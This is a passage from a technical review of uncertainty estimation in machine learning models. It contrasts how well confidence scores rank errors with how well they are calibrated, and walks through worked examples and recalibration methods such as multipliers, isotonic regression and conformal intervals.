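| 8 billion | 0.587 | 0.226 | 0.734 | 0.299 | 0.732 |
| 14 billion | 0.632 | 0.178 | 0.768 | 0.247 | 0.723 |
| 32 billion | 0.697 | 0.082 | 0.817 | 0.218 | 0.705 |

With sampled agreement, both ranking and calibration improved with model size, apart from a negligible dip in AUROC at 8 billion parameters. With hedging, on the same models and questions, calibration improved with size but ranking mostly got worse. Someone who had studied only sampled agreement in these models could reasonably have concluded that ranking and calibration improve together.

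Agreement among sampled answers isn't always a good way to rank predictions by how likely they are to be right. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about medical images. A score based on the probability of the answer label was among the best at separating right from wrong answers on 11 of the 12 models, but it was also among the worst calibrated on several. Measures based on the consistency of repeated answers seldom ranked best but were better calibrated. The paper recommends using the label score to decide when a model should decline to answer, and a better-calibrated measure to show a doctor how confident the model is. A hospital that wanted to do both would need either two scores or one that it had recalibrated.

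### One network, several best temperatures

In an older study, *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures*, Wolf, Balaji and colleagues (2024) examined the conflict within a single model. The network labels every pixel of a driving scene as road, sky, pedestrian and so on. Using 200 test images, they varied its temperature from 0.1 to 10 and looked for the best value under each of several measures.

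The expected calibration error was lowest at a temperature of 0.4, and the logarithmic score was best at 0.6. AUSE, the area between the filtered curve and the oracle curve, was lowest at 0.9 when the researchers sorted pixels by entropy and at 1.8 when they sorted them by the highest class probability. Lower temperatures make a network more confident, so the calibration result implies that this one started out underconfident. Raising the temperature to 1.8 to improve filtering by the highest probability would have made the underconfidence worse.

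Wolf and colleagues treat AUSE as a measure of calibration and conclude that calibration measures are inconsistent, which they see as an obstacle to approving such networks for safety-critical use in cars. Much of the inconsistency goes away if AUSE is read as a measure of ranking, although a change of temperature can still reorder the pixels when there are 19 classes. The gap between 0.4 and 0.6 is harder to explain this way, since the calibration error and the logarithmic score both respond to the size of the probabilities. However, the logarithmic score also rewards sharpness, and the calibration error depends mostly on the very confident pixels, which made up most of the data. The study used one network and 200 images, so the particular temperatures mean little for other systems.

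### Better ranking with worse calibration

In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) found a case where filtering and calibration moved in opposite directions when models were applied to new data. They used ensembles of ten networks, each of which predicts a molecule's energy and a variance from the positions of its atoms, and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data. Some ensembles trained only on 5,000 accurate energies that take a lot of computation to produce. Others first trained on 50,000 less accurate energies that take less computation.

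The researchers tested every ensemble on two kinds of unfamiliar input, using AUSE to measure ranking and a version of the binned error-versus-uncertainty test to measure calibration. On molecules missing from training, ranking was slightly better than on familiar molecules and calibration barely changed. On distorted, higher-energy arrangements of familiar molecules, ranking also improved, but the calibration error grew about fourfold for the ensembles trained only on accurate energies and sevenfold for the others. The spread of the predictions helped identify which arrangements would have larger errors, but it badly underestimated the size of those errors. The researchers attribute the better ranking to the larger errors at high energies, which are easier to put in order.

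Training first on the energies that take less compute also had a mixed effect. It improved accuracy and ranking on all four test sets and slightly improved the calibration of the total uncertainty on three, but it made calibration substantially worse on the fourth, the high-energy arrangements. A team that compared the two training methods by their filtered curves would have chosen this one on all four test sets.

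The two properties also changed at different times during training. Ranking on new data settled within a few dozen passes through the training set. When the networks trained only on accurate energies, calibration peaked and then worsened for the rest of the run. Tolloso and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. Each network learns its variance from its errors on the training molecules, and those errors keep shrinking as it fits them more closely. It then predicts similarly small variances for new molecules, where its errors haven't shrunk. This process preserves the order of the uncertainties, so someone watching only the filtered curve would see no reason to stop training.

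*Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) used dropout with two networks that outline tumours in brain scans. Both were very good at giving higher uncertainty to the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) they labelled wrongly, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.975. But their calibration differed greatly in the part of the tumour that lights up under a contrast agent. One network's calibration error was 0.14 to 0.23, depending on which voxels the researchers counted, and the other's was 0.89 to 0.95. Errors near 0.9 mean the stated probabilities were almost the reverse of the truth. The AUROCs and calibration errors may not cover quite the same voxels, though. Most of a scan is easy to label, which can lift an AUROC, while the calibration errors concern one small and difficult region.

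In engineering, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) tested dropout, a five-network ensemble and a Gaussian process on simulated airflow over cars. All three generally gave higher uncertainty to places on the car with larger errors. The researchers then multiplied the uncertainties for each predicted quantity by a factor fitted on separate cars, and interval coverage on new cars of the same body style came close to its stated level. They computed rank correlation separately for each quantity, so this rescaling could not have changed it. Across their three data sets, the best method depended on both the data and the measure.

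### Small samples and coarse scores

Some comparisons of ranking and calibration use very few questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared confidence signals from GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Agreement among repeated answers had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence. But stated confidence had the better area under the risk–coverage curve (0.30 against 0.44, where lower is better), so the two measures of ranking disagreed. A combination of signals had the lowest calibration error, 0.13. With 50 answers at around 50% confidence and five equal bins, a perfectly calibrated score would have an error of about 0.12 from chance alone, so the sample is too small to distinguish good calibration from bad at that level. The paper reports that all the differences fall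 within wide margins of error.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem. On trivia questions, blending several confidence signals raised one DeepSeek model's AUROC and slightly worsened its calibration error. The model made only nine errors in the audited sample, and the uncertainty interval for the change in AUROC ran from −0.03 to 0.09, so the gain could easily be noise rather than another case of the two measures diverging.

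The same study shows why agreement among a few samples makes a poor probability estimate. The researchers drew three extra answers per question and counted how many supported the original. This count was the weakest ranking signal for both models tested, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. For four of the DeepSeek model's nine errors, all three extra answers supported the original. Read as a probability, unanimous support means 100% confidence, which even one such error shows is too high. Three samples can express only four levels of confidence, and 90% is not one of them.

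For that reason, some researchers leave calibration out. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates agreement by AUROC alone because the share of matching answers is coarse, depends on the number of samples and may rank answers correctly without being on the right scale. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) sampled five grades for each student answer from 14 language models and judged each uncertainty score by four measures of how well it ranked the mistakes. Ranking suits their purpose of deciding which grades a teacher should check. A teacher who wanted to know how many of the unchecked grades were wrong would have to mark a sample of them.

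## When a good filtered curve misleads

A falling filtered curve is usually, though not always, fair evidence that the score ranks predictions well, but it doesn't show that the model is calibrated. The curve is also too coarse to distinguish one score from another. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) plots such curves for several measures of uncertainty and finds that they all improve steadily. It describes the curves as a coarse visual check that doesn't allow rigorous statistical comparison.

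### Small quantities have small errors

Predictions for long deliveries are usually off by more minutes than predictions for short ones, and the sampled predictions for a long delivery usually vary by more minutes too. Dropping the predictions with the widest spreads therefore removes mostly long deliveries, and the average error falls because the remaining deliveries are shorter.

Suppose a third of the orders take about 20 minutes, a third take 40 and a third take 80, and the spread grows with the delivery time. In case 1 the typical errors are 2, 4 and 8 minutes, always 10% of the delivery time. In case 2 they are 3, 4 and 6 minutes.

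| Orders retained | Error, case 1 (minutes) | Relative error, case 1 | Error, case 2 (minutes) | Relative error, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.7 | 10% | 4.3 | 10.8% |
| 20 and 40 minutes | 3.0 | 10% | 3.5 | 12.5% |
| 20 minutes only | 2.0 | 10% | 3.0 | 15% |

In case 1, filtering cuts the error by more than half, although the model is off by the same percentage throughout. In case 2, the error in minutes falls while the relative error rises.

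For a customer who cares about the error in minutes, predictions for short deliveries are safer. But the dispatcher didn't need 20 runs per order to find them, because sorting the orders by predicted time would have produced the same curve.

Replotting the curve with relative error exposes the problem, as does adding a baseline curve that filters on the predicted value alone. If the baseline matches the original curve, the spread has added nothing beyond the predicted value. The baseline is the more dependable check, since relative error becomes erratic when true values are close to zero. A dispatcher with enough data can also filter by spread within bands of similar predicted time, so that the size of the prediction can't explain a drop in error.

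*Uncertainty Modelling in Deep Networks* (2018), on forecasting short and noisy series, plots mean absolute error against the fraction of forecasts retained, because large errors would bother the product's users. That is a sensible reason, but if the series differ in scale, the curve can fall just because the filter removes the series with the largest values.

Squaring the errors strengthens the effect. *A Bayesian Hybrid Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Method for Large Language Models* (2025) predicts customer satisfaction from drug reviews and reports that dropping the 10% most uncertain predictions lowers the mean squared error by 18.45%. The root-mean-square error falls by only 9.7%. If quantities were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and every error were the same percentage of its quantity, dropping the largest 10% of quantities would lower the mean squared error by 19%,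 because 0.9² = 0.81. This doesn't show that size explains the drug-review result, but a reduction of about that much can't rule it out.

### Filtering changes who is left

The predictions that pass a threshold usually come from easier cases than the full test set. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) compares automated methods that assess answers in job interviews and can decline to give an assessment. One method had a disagreement rate of 1.95% on the 71.30% of answers that it assessed, and another had 4.50% on 92.59%. According to the paper, the lower rate may reflect the removal of difficult cases rather than better assessment. Chance may also play a part, since the percentages would fit a test set of only 216 answers, with 3 disagreements among 154 assessed answers for the first method and 9 among 200 for the second. Comparing the methods only on answers that both assessed would be fairer.

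The problem gets worse when the easy cases belong to one group and the hard cases to another. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five data sets in which a clue usually points to the right answer but can mislead. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other colours. A network can use gender as a clue because blond men appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

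In one set of experiments, the confidence score was 1/s, where s was the standard deviation of the predicted answer's probability across ten runs of each input with 10% dropout. Average accuracy rose steadily on all five data sets as the filtering became stricter. The accuracy of the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before filtering, tended to fall on CelebA, did not rise consistently on three other data sets, and rose slowly on the fifth.

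That fifth data set was MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Jones and colleagues report results on it for a different score, computed from the output probability of a single run. When they kept half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Filtering therefore cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group, compared with more than three-quarters in the next worst.

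The misleading clue explains the pattern because, when it points to the wrong answer, the network is often both wrong and confident. A stricter threshold can then remove the group's right answers faster than its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues analyse this using the margin, which equals the confidence score if the answer is right and the negative of that score if it is wrong. Filtering removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. Jones and colleagues prove that if a group's margins follow a bell curve (or any of a broad family of symmetric curves), filtering raises the group's accuracy when that accuracy starts at 50% or more and lowers it otherwise.

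In the invented example below, the margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for the majority and −0.5 for the minority. The filter keeps answers with a confidence of at least 1.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Accuracy before filtering | 93.3% | 30.9% | 87.1% |
| Fraction retained | 69.8% | 37.5% | 66.5% |
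| Accuracy after filtering | 99.1% | 17.8% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy under the group-agnostic reference | 97.3% | 53.3% | 94.5% |

Within the minority, this confidence score ranks less accurate answers above more accurate ones, but someone who saw only the column for everyone would call it a good score.

The last row is the group-agnostic reference, a check that Jones and colleagues devised. It keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real filter, so its overall accuracy is identical, but it draws each kind at random without regard to group. If a group does worse under the real filter than under the reference, the filter favours the other groups. On the real data sets, filtering by the single-run score left the worst groups with much lower accuracy than the reference did.

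*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) gives a summary number that analysts could also compute within each group. The number is the area between the random line and the actual curve, divided by the area between the random line and the oracle curve. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0 means random ranking, and a negative value means the confidence score is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

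More recent models can show the same problem. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested models that classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. The confidence score was the gap between the two best-matching classes, from a single run. One data set, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds that may or may not match their habitat. For one model with very simple descriptions, lowering the target fraction retained from 90% to 70% reduced the overall error from 37.2% to 34.7% but raised the error in the worst group from 73.0% to 78.6%.

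With descriptions that named 200 bird species, the models were much more accurate and filtering did reduce the worst group's error, though by less than it should have. At a target of 80%, one model's worst group had an error of 28.1%, compared with 22.7% under the group-agnostic reference.

Sahoo and colleagues also swapped the backgrounds behind the same birds. With the species descriptions, switching between land and water backgrounds moved the score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. The score partly measured how well the bird matched its background.

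On Waterbirds, using the strength of the best match as the confidence score instead narrowed the gap between the overall fraction retained and the fraction retained in the least-retained group. With the species descriptions and a target of 80%, the gap shrank from between 13 and 22 percentage points to between 4 and 6, but overall error rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second data set, which shows 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised the error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Adding random noise to a score also evens out retention across groups, so Sahoo and colleagues compare every apparent improvement with the effect of adding noise. On the second data set, adding noise did better for one of the three models.

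A single threshold also rejects small groups most often, because the model has seen fewer examples of them and is less certain about them, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out. The imbalance can be mild. When *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) set aside 20% of a model's predictions about school pupils' performance, the share set aside was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but it rose from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper doesn't call this unfair, because it found no group whose predictions were set aside more often than the difficulty of its cases warranted.

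Someone can also create the imbalance deliberately. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that an attacker can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while its accuracy stays high. The proposed defence includes a calibration check, which makes sense because artificially low confidence leaves accuracy higher than the stated probability.

A paper should report the fraction retained alongside the error for every group that matters, because a low error may mean only that the filter has rejected nearly everyone in the group. The better remedy, where available, is a model that is about equally accurate for every group before filtering. When Jones and colleagues trained such models, filtering reduced error in the worst groups too, but the training required group labels.

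### Samples that agree on a wrong answer

The spread can't reveal an error that all the samples share, and such errors appear at the confident end of a filtered curve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls them self-consistent errors. The researchers sampled 15 more answers from a language model for each question it had got wrong, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer.

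Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Its samples are unanimous on 600 of the questions, and it gets 540 of these right and 60 wrong. Keeping only the unanimous answers raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, so the filtered curve looks respectable. But the 60 wrong answers have the same score as the 540 right ones, so no threshold can reduce the error below 10%.

The samples can also reproduce an error in the training labels. If annotators choose each label by majority vote, a 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote produce the same label. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, note that training a network repeatedly on such labels shows how much the fitted networks vary, but doesn't by itself recover the disagreement lost in the vote. If the test labels come from the same kind of vote, the filtered curve won't show that disagreement either.

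*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, September 2026) shows that a model can agree with itself much more than it agrees with people. Seven language models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Each model did 12 versions of the task three times, with the versions differing in details such as whether the model saw one tweet at a time or six. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same version, 0.76 between different versions given to the same model, and 0.54 between a model and the majority of human annotators. A researcher who ran one version repeatedly and saw almost no spread could easily have overestimated how well the labels matched human judgement.

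In half of the versions, the researchers also asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100%. This number was not computed from the spread of its answers. They then compared the stated confidence with how often the label agreed with each of four references. The table gives the calibration error for each reference.

| Reference | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same version | 0.074 | 0.096 |
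| The same model on a different version | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| One human annotator | 0.218 | 0.163 |
| The majority of human annotators | 0.160 | 0.111 |

The model's stated confidence matched its own repeated outputs better than it matched human labels, although for hate speech it matched the majority label almost as well. Offensive language and hate speech have no single correct standard, so part of the gap reflects disagreement among people. Stated confidence also depended on the format, falling by an average of 6.6 percentage points for offensive language when the same tweets came in batches of six.

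These are calibration errors, but Reiter and colleagues also measured how well low confidence identified the tweets whose label changed between versions. The AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, depending on the model and the type of label. So confidence can rank tweets well by how stable the model's labels are. A filtered curve that counted agreement with the model's other outputs as success would probably look better than one based on human labels.

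Analysts can catch shared errors only with answers from outside the model. The easiest check is to have someone verify a random sample of the most confident predictions. If their error rate is no lower than that of the next most confident band, raising the threshold further won't help.

### A ranking that fails on messier inputs

A confidence score can rank answers well on a clean test set and poorly on the inputs that people actually send. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2027), released in August 2026, tested diffusion language models, which start with a fully hidden answer and reveal it over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The confidence score was an average of the probabilities of the revealed tokens in a single answer.

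The researchers tested LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 400 school mathematics problems, first in their original form and then with some neighbouring letters swapped.

| | Clean text | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 37.3% |
| Mean confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Calibration error | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the score lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. With swapped letters, keeping only the more confident half of the answers reduced the error from 63% to just 57.5%. Mean confidence barely changed, so monitoring the scores alone would have given little warning.

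Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model silently turns the damaged question into a coherent one and solves that. Its confidence then reflects how well the answer fits the new question, which may not be the one the user asked. Rescaling the confidence cut the calibration error from 0.610 to 0.133 but left the AUROC at 0.575.

The failure was specific to this score. Under the same noise, agreement with ten extra sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.842, and agreement with one had 0.711. The AUROC of Llama 3, a conventional model of similar size, also fell, from 0.741 to 0.628. This drop was larger than LLaDA's, but Llama 3's AUROC remained further above chance.

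A filtered curve is evidence only about inputs like those in the test set. Researchers can add typing errors or blur to the test inputs, or remove some readings, and plot the curve again. A dispatcher whose model performed well in summer should redraw the curve with deliveries from the first weeks of snow.

### The best of many curves

Some points on a curve look better by chance than they would on new data, and choosing a threshold by its test result favours those points. The same happens when researchers try several scores, dropout rates or numbers of runs and publish the best curve.

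Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and a researcher tries ten useless, independent scores, each of which retains 50 answers. A given score has a 4.8% chance of retaining five errors or fewer, which would appear to at least halve the error rate, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 39%. Searching along a single curve for the best threshold creates a bias in the same direction, but a weaker one, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases.

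The remedy is to choose the score and threshold on separate data, then use the test set once. Rabanser plots results with thresholds set on validation data beside those with thresholds set directly on the test data, which shows how much the choice matters. Sahoo and colleagues fixed their scores and settings on validation images before the final test, and disclosed one earlier run on the test images. Their thresholds, meant to retain 80% of the Waterbirds images, retained 77% to 82% of the test images. When they moved to the second data set without changing anything, the score that had treated groups more evenly on the first no longer had a clear advantage.

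Strict thresholds leave few cases, so Sahoo and colleagues don't report an error for any group with fewer than 25 retained images. When the score comes from only a few runs, strict thresholds also retain cases whose spread is small by chance.

Wrong labels also collect among the most confident predictions. Jones and colleagues trained models to be fair across groups, and accuracy on two MultiNLI groups dropped at very strict thresholds, where less than 1% of each group remained. They read the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 had the wrong label, so the model may have been right about many of them. Reading the most confident "errors" takes about an hour and can change how the whole right-hand end of the curve should be interpreted.

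### Several answers to one question

Researchers often sample several answers to each question and score every answer separately. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so ten of them contain less information than answers to ten different questions.

Suppose a curve retains 1,000 answers, ten for each of 100 questions, and 90% are right. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the variance is larger by a factor of

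1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5.

The margin of error becomes 4.4 points, the same as with only about 180 independent answers, so a three-point improvement from filtering might be noise.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a calibration test can also reject a perfectly calibrated score if it treats answers as independent when answers to the same question share errors. The paper's own test averages the results within each question, then compares only different questions with each other.

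Dividing the data requires the same care. If some answers to a question go into the validation set and others into the test set, the threshold is chosen using a question that also appears in the test. Dey and colleagues keep all the answers to a question on the same side of every split.

Images can also depend on one another, as can deliveries. In their background experiment, Sahoo and colleagues made four pictures from each bird, so they computed their margins of error by resampling birds instead of pictures. The dispatcher should resample whole days, since one traffic jam can delay 50 orders.

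## Turning a raw spread into a calibrated uncertainty

If a dispatcher's spreads rank the orders well but have the wrong size, the dispatcher can keep the spreads and correct their size. Completed deliveries that were not used in training each supply a spread s and an error e. The dispatcher uses these pairs to fit a map that converts any spread into a stated uncertainty u. For a classifier, the map converts a score into a probability of being right. A reciprocal-spread score is computed without this step, so nobody has compared it with errors.

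### One multiplier

The simplest map multiplies every spread by the same number k, so that u = ks. To find k, set the mean squared z-score to 1 over the m deliveries in the fitting set:

(1/m) Σ (e/ks)² = 1, which gives k = √[(1/m) Σ (e/s)²].

The multiplier k is the root mean square of the z-scores e/s, where e is a delivery's error and s is its raw spread. If errors are typically twice as large as the spreads, k is 2. The same value gives the best logarithmic score when errors follow a bell curve. Each delivery contributes ln k + ½(e/(ks))² to that score, plus terms without k, and the average has zero slope with respect to k exactly when k² equals the mean of (e/s)².

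This guarantees average calibration on the fitting set and roughly the same on new deliveries of the same kind. It needs little data, because k is the only number to estimate. With bell-curve errors and spreads of the right proportions, the standard error of k is about 10% with 50 deliveries and 5% with 200. Multiplying by k leaves the predictions in the same order, so the filtered curve doesn't change. But k is valid only for the settings that produced the spreads, so a dispatcher who changes the number of runs, the dropout rate or the temperature has to fit it again. For example, a perfect set of five runs has a mean squared z-score of 2.4, so it needs a multiplier of 1.55, while a perfect set of 20 needs 1.08.

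Levi and colleagues used a multiplier to scale the noise that a single network predicts. Laves, Ihler and colleagues extended this method to networks sampled with dropout in *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (2020), and reported fuller results in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021). They scaled the total uncertainty, which combines the dropout spread with the predicted noise, for three networks on each of four medical tasks. All 12 multipliers were above 1, ranging from 1.26 to 3.98, so the uncertainty was too low in every case before scaling.

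One of the networks estimated children's ages from scans of their hands, and its 90% intervals contained only about half of the true ages. Its multiplier was 2.54, which fits this result well, since a 90% interval that is 2.54 times too narrow contains 48% of the true values if errors follow a bell curve. After scaling, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of the true values in every case, but some intervals at lower levels were too wide. Laves and colleagues suspect that this happened because the fitting sets were small and the errors didn't follow a bell curve. A few very large errors would make these intervals too wide, because the multiplier k depends on squared errors.

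When they rejected the most uncertain predictions, the error fell steadily with the scaled dropout uncertainties but at first rose with an ensemble. They attribute this difference to the ensemble's poorer calibration, but scaling doesn't change how predictions are ranked by uncertainty, so it can't have caused the difference. The dropout network must have ranked its predictions better than the ensemble even before scaling.

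### Too small in one range, too large in another

Suppose half the orders are easy, with a spread of 1 minute and a typical error of 2 minutes, and half are hard, with a spread of 9 minutes and a typical error of 6 minutes. The easy orders need a multiplier of 2 and the hard ones need 0.67. The mean squared z-score is (4 + 0.44)/2 = 2.22, so the single multiplier k is 1.49. Scaling by k gives the easy orders an uncertainty of 1.49 minutes, which is still too small, and the hard ones 13.4 minutes, which is further from the typical error of 6 than the raw spread of 9 was. The mean squared z-score is now 1, so a check of average calibration would not detect either error.

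A multiplier also can't add the observation noise that the spread leaves out, because that noise adds the same amount to every prediction's variance. The map u² = bs² + c can add it, but it requires estimating a second number. In this example, b = 0.4 and c = 3.6 give the correct uncertainties of 2 and 6 minutes.

One network that Laves and colleagues tested, which located surgical instruments in video, may have had this problem. Its multiplier of 3.50 raised every predicted variance about twelvefold, but the network's calibration error stayed the same, at about the size of its mean squared error. Scaling had probably replaced uncertainties that were too small with many that were too large.

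Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found a clearer case with the probabilities from Laya, a model that reads a text and picks from a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket. Laya's confidence comes from a single run and is adjusted with a temperature instead of a multiplier. On questions with 11 or more options, average confidence was 95% and accuracy was 72%. On questions with three to five options, confidence was about 5 percentage points too low. Using one temperature for all questions raised the expected calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group of questions lowered the average of the groups' calibration errors from 0.143 to 0.073.

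Calibrating each group separately can change the ranking of predictions, because it can raise one group's confidence relative to another's. Khan and Misri looked for a single confidence threshold that would keep the error rate at about 10%. With the original confidences, the model could answer only 6.9% of the questions, compared with 46.3% after separate calibration. But keeping the original confidences and setting a separate threshold for each group allowed it to answer 45.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from treating the groups separately, which a user can do without calibration.

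### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a map from spread to squared error that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. The dispatcher first sorts the deliveries by spread. Wherever a squared error is smaller than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the sequence never decreases. The square root of each fitted value is the stated uncertainty. The table applies this to the eight deliveries from the filtered-curve example.

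| Order | Spread (minutes) | Squared error | Fitted squared error | Stated uncertainty (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 9 | 3.0 |
| D | 2.5 | 36 | 25.7 | 5.1 |
| E | 4 | 16 | 25.7 | 5.1 |
| F | 5 | 25 | 25.7 | 5.1 |
| G | 8 | 81 | 81 | 9.0 |
| H | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |

Within each merged block, the mean squared error equals u² exactly, so the result is calibrated at each level on the fitting set. With enough data, the same should hold approximately on new deliveries, provided that typical error rises with spread. Isotonic regression would correct the uncertainties for easy and hard orders to 2 and 6 minutes. It never reverses the order of two predictions, but it creates ties, so a dispatcher with time to check only one of D, E and F would have to choose by their raw spreads.

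Orders C, G and H show the main weakness. Each forms a block of its own, so its stated uncertainty is just the error of that one delivery. Larger fitting sets reduce this problem. In Khan and Misri's experiments, fitting a temperature worked nearly as well as it could with 10 labelled questions per group. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, needed about 20 to reach a comparably low calibration error, and isotonic regression needed about 80.

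Laves and colleagues saw the same trade-off with another flexible map, a small neural network. With 600 breast-tissue images for fitting, the network raised one model's calibration error from 0.11 to 0.36, while the multiplier raised it to 0.15. With 2,000 of the hand scans for fitting, the network reduced another model's error from 0.30 to 0.03, while the multiplier reduced it only to 0.12.

### Correcting dropout spreads in molecular maps

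*Confidence-guided cryo-EM map optimisation with LocScale-2.0* uses isotonic regression to correct dropout spreads that were systematically smaller than the errors. It fits an isotonic function from the spread at each voxel to the error there, using 11 molecular maps kept out of training.

Most voxels in such a map are empty background, and including them would have pulled the fitted uncertainties down. The developers therefore left out voxels with a variance below 0.005, although they acknowledge that this causes some miscalibration where the real signal is weak. Every spread above a cap gets the same uncertainty. The 11 maps contain a huge number of voxels, but errors within one map are likely to be related, so the voxel count overstates the effective size of the fitting set. The developers had no true structures to compare with, so they measured error against a second version of each map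 that keeps more of the experimental data.

The developers fitted the absolute errors instead of the squared ones, so the fitted value estimates the average absolute error, which for a bell curve is only about 80% of the standard deviation. The software then uses this value as a standard deviation to compute a z-score for each voxel, which it converts to a scale from −100 to 100. The developers treat scores between −80 and 80 as reliable and say that this range corresponds to the central 80% of a bell curve. If the errors do follow bell curves, about 31% of voxels would fall outside that range rather than 20%, and about 12% would fall beyond ±95 rather than 5%. Multiplying the fitted values by 1.25, or fitting squared errors and taking the square root, would correct this. The fit was still worthwhile because the raw spreads were too small to use as stated uncertainties.

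### From a score to a probability

*Globally scalable glacier mapping by deep learning matches expert delineation accuracy* reports a much larger correction, for a model that marks glaciers on satellite images. The researchers averaged the class probabilities over repeated dropout runs and used one minus the scaled entropy as the confidence score. They then used kernel ridge regression to fit a smooth curve from score to accuracy on validation images, which reduced the expected calibration error from 0.814 to 0.007. For softmax scores, the ordinary output probabilities from a single run, the error fell from 0.805 to 0.007. The researchers concluded that the single run could replace dropout sampling with less computation.

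The starting value of 0.814 is extreme. Because the model was underconfident, its average score can't have been above about 0.19, however accurate it was. The researchers attribute this partly to a training technique that discourages extreme probabilities. The entropy score also contributes, since it turns a 90% probability between two classes into only 0.53. Much of the improvement therefore came from putting the score on the right scale.

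The researchers plotted the corrected confidences on the same validation images they used to fit the curve, so the best evidence is the calibration error of 0.006 on separate images that differed in place, date or sensor. The confidences also helped to locate mistakes, since the 95% confidence bands around the glacier edges contained 84% of the misclassified pixels. The model still did badly on ice mélange, a floating mixture of broken ice, which it sometimes labelled as glacier with high confidence.

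The same kind of map can turn agreement among a language model's answers into a probability. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits such a map without needing the correct answers. It starts with a confidence score for each answer, draws a second answer to each question in a fitting set, and records whether the two agree. Isotonic regression then maps the score to the rate of agreement, so a confidence of 80% means that another answer would match this one 80% of the time.

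That is calibration against the model's own answers, which can agree and still be wrong. The paper treats the gap between agreement and correctness as a separate quantity, and says it stays small only under an additional assumption. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* suggests that this assumption is often poor. In 12 comparisons across models and benchmarks, the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer was always positive but never above 0.6. To estimate the probability of being right, users can fit the map to questions with known answers. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) includes this approach among its baselines, applying Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the share of models that give the most common answer.

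### Conformal intervals scaled by the spread

A dispatcher who promises delivery windows needs intervals, and conformal prediction sets their width directly from past errors. The version that uses the spread has four steps:

1. For each of n deliveries in the fitting set, divide the absolute error by the spread.
2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest.
3. For 95% intervals, take the ratio at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
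4. For a new order, state the interval as the prediction plus or minus qs.

With 199 past deliveries, q is the 190th smallest ratio. If the new order is exchangeable with the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to land in any of the 200 possible positions, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than q. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve and the spread is a poor guide to their size. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past deliveries, but more are better because the guarantee is an average over possible fitting sets. With 199 deliveries, the coverage from one set can easily be a point or two above or below 95%.

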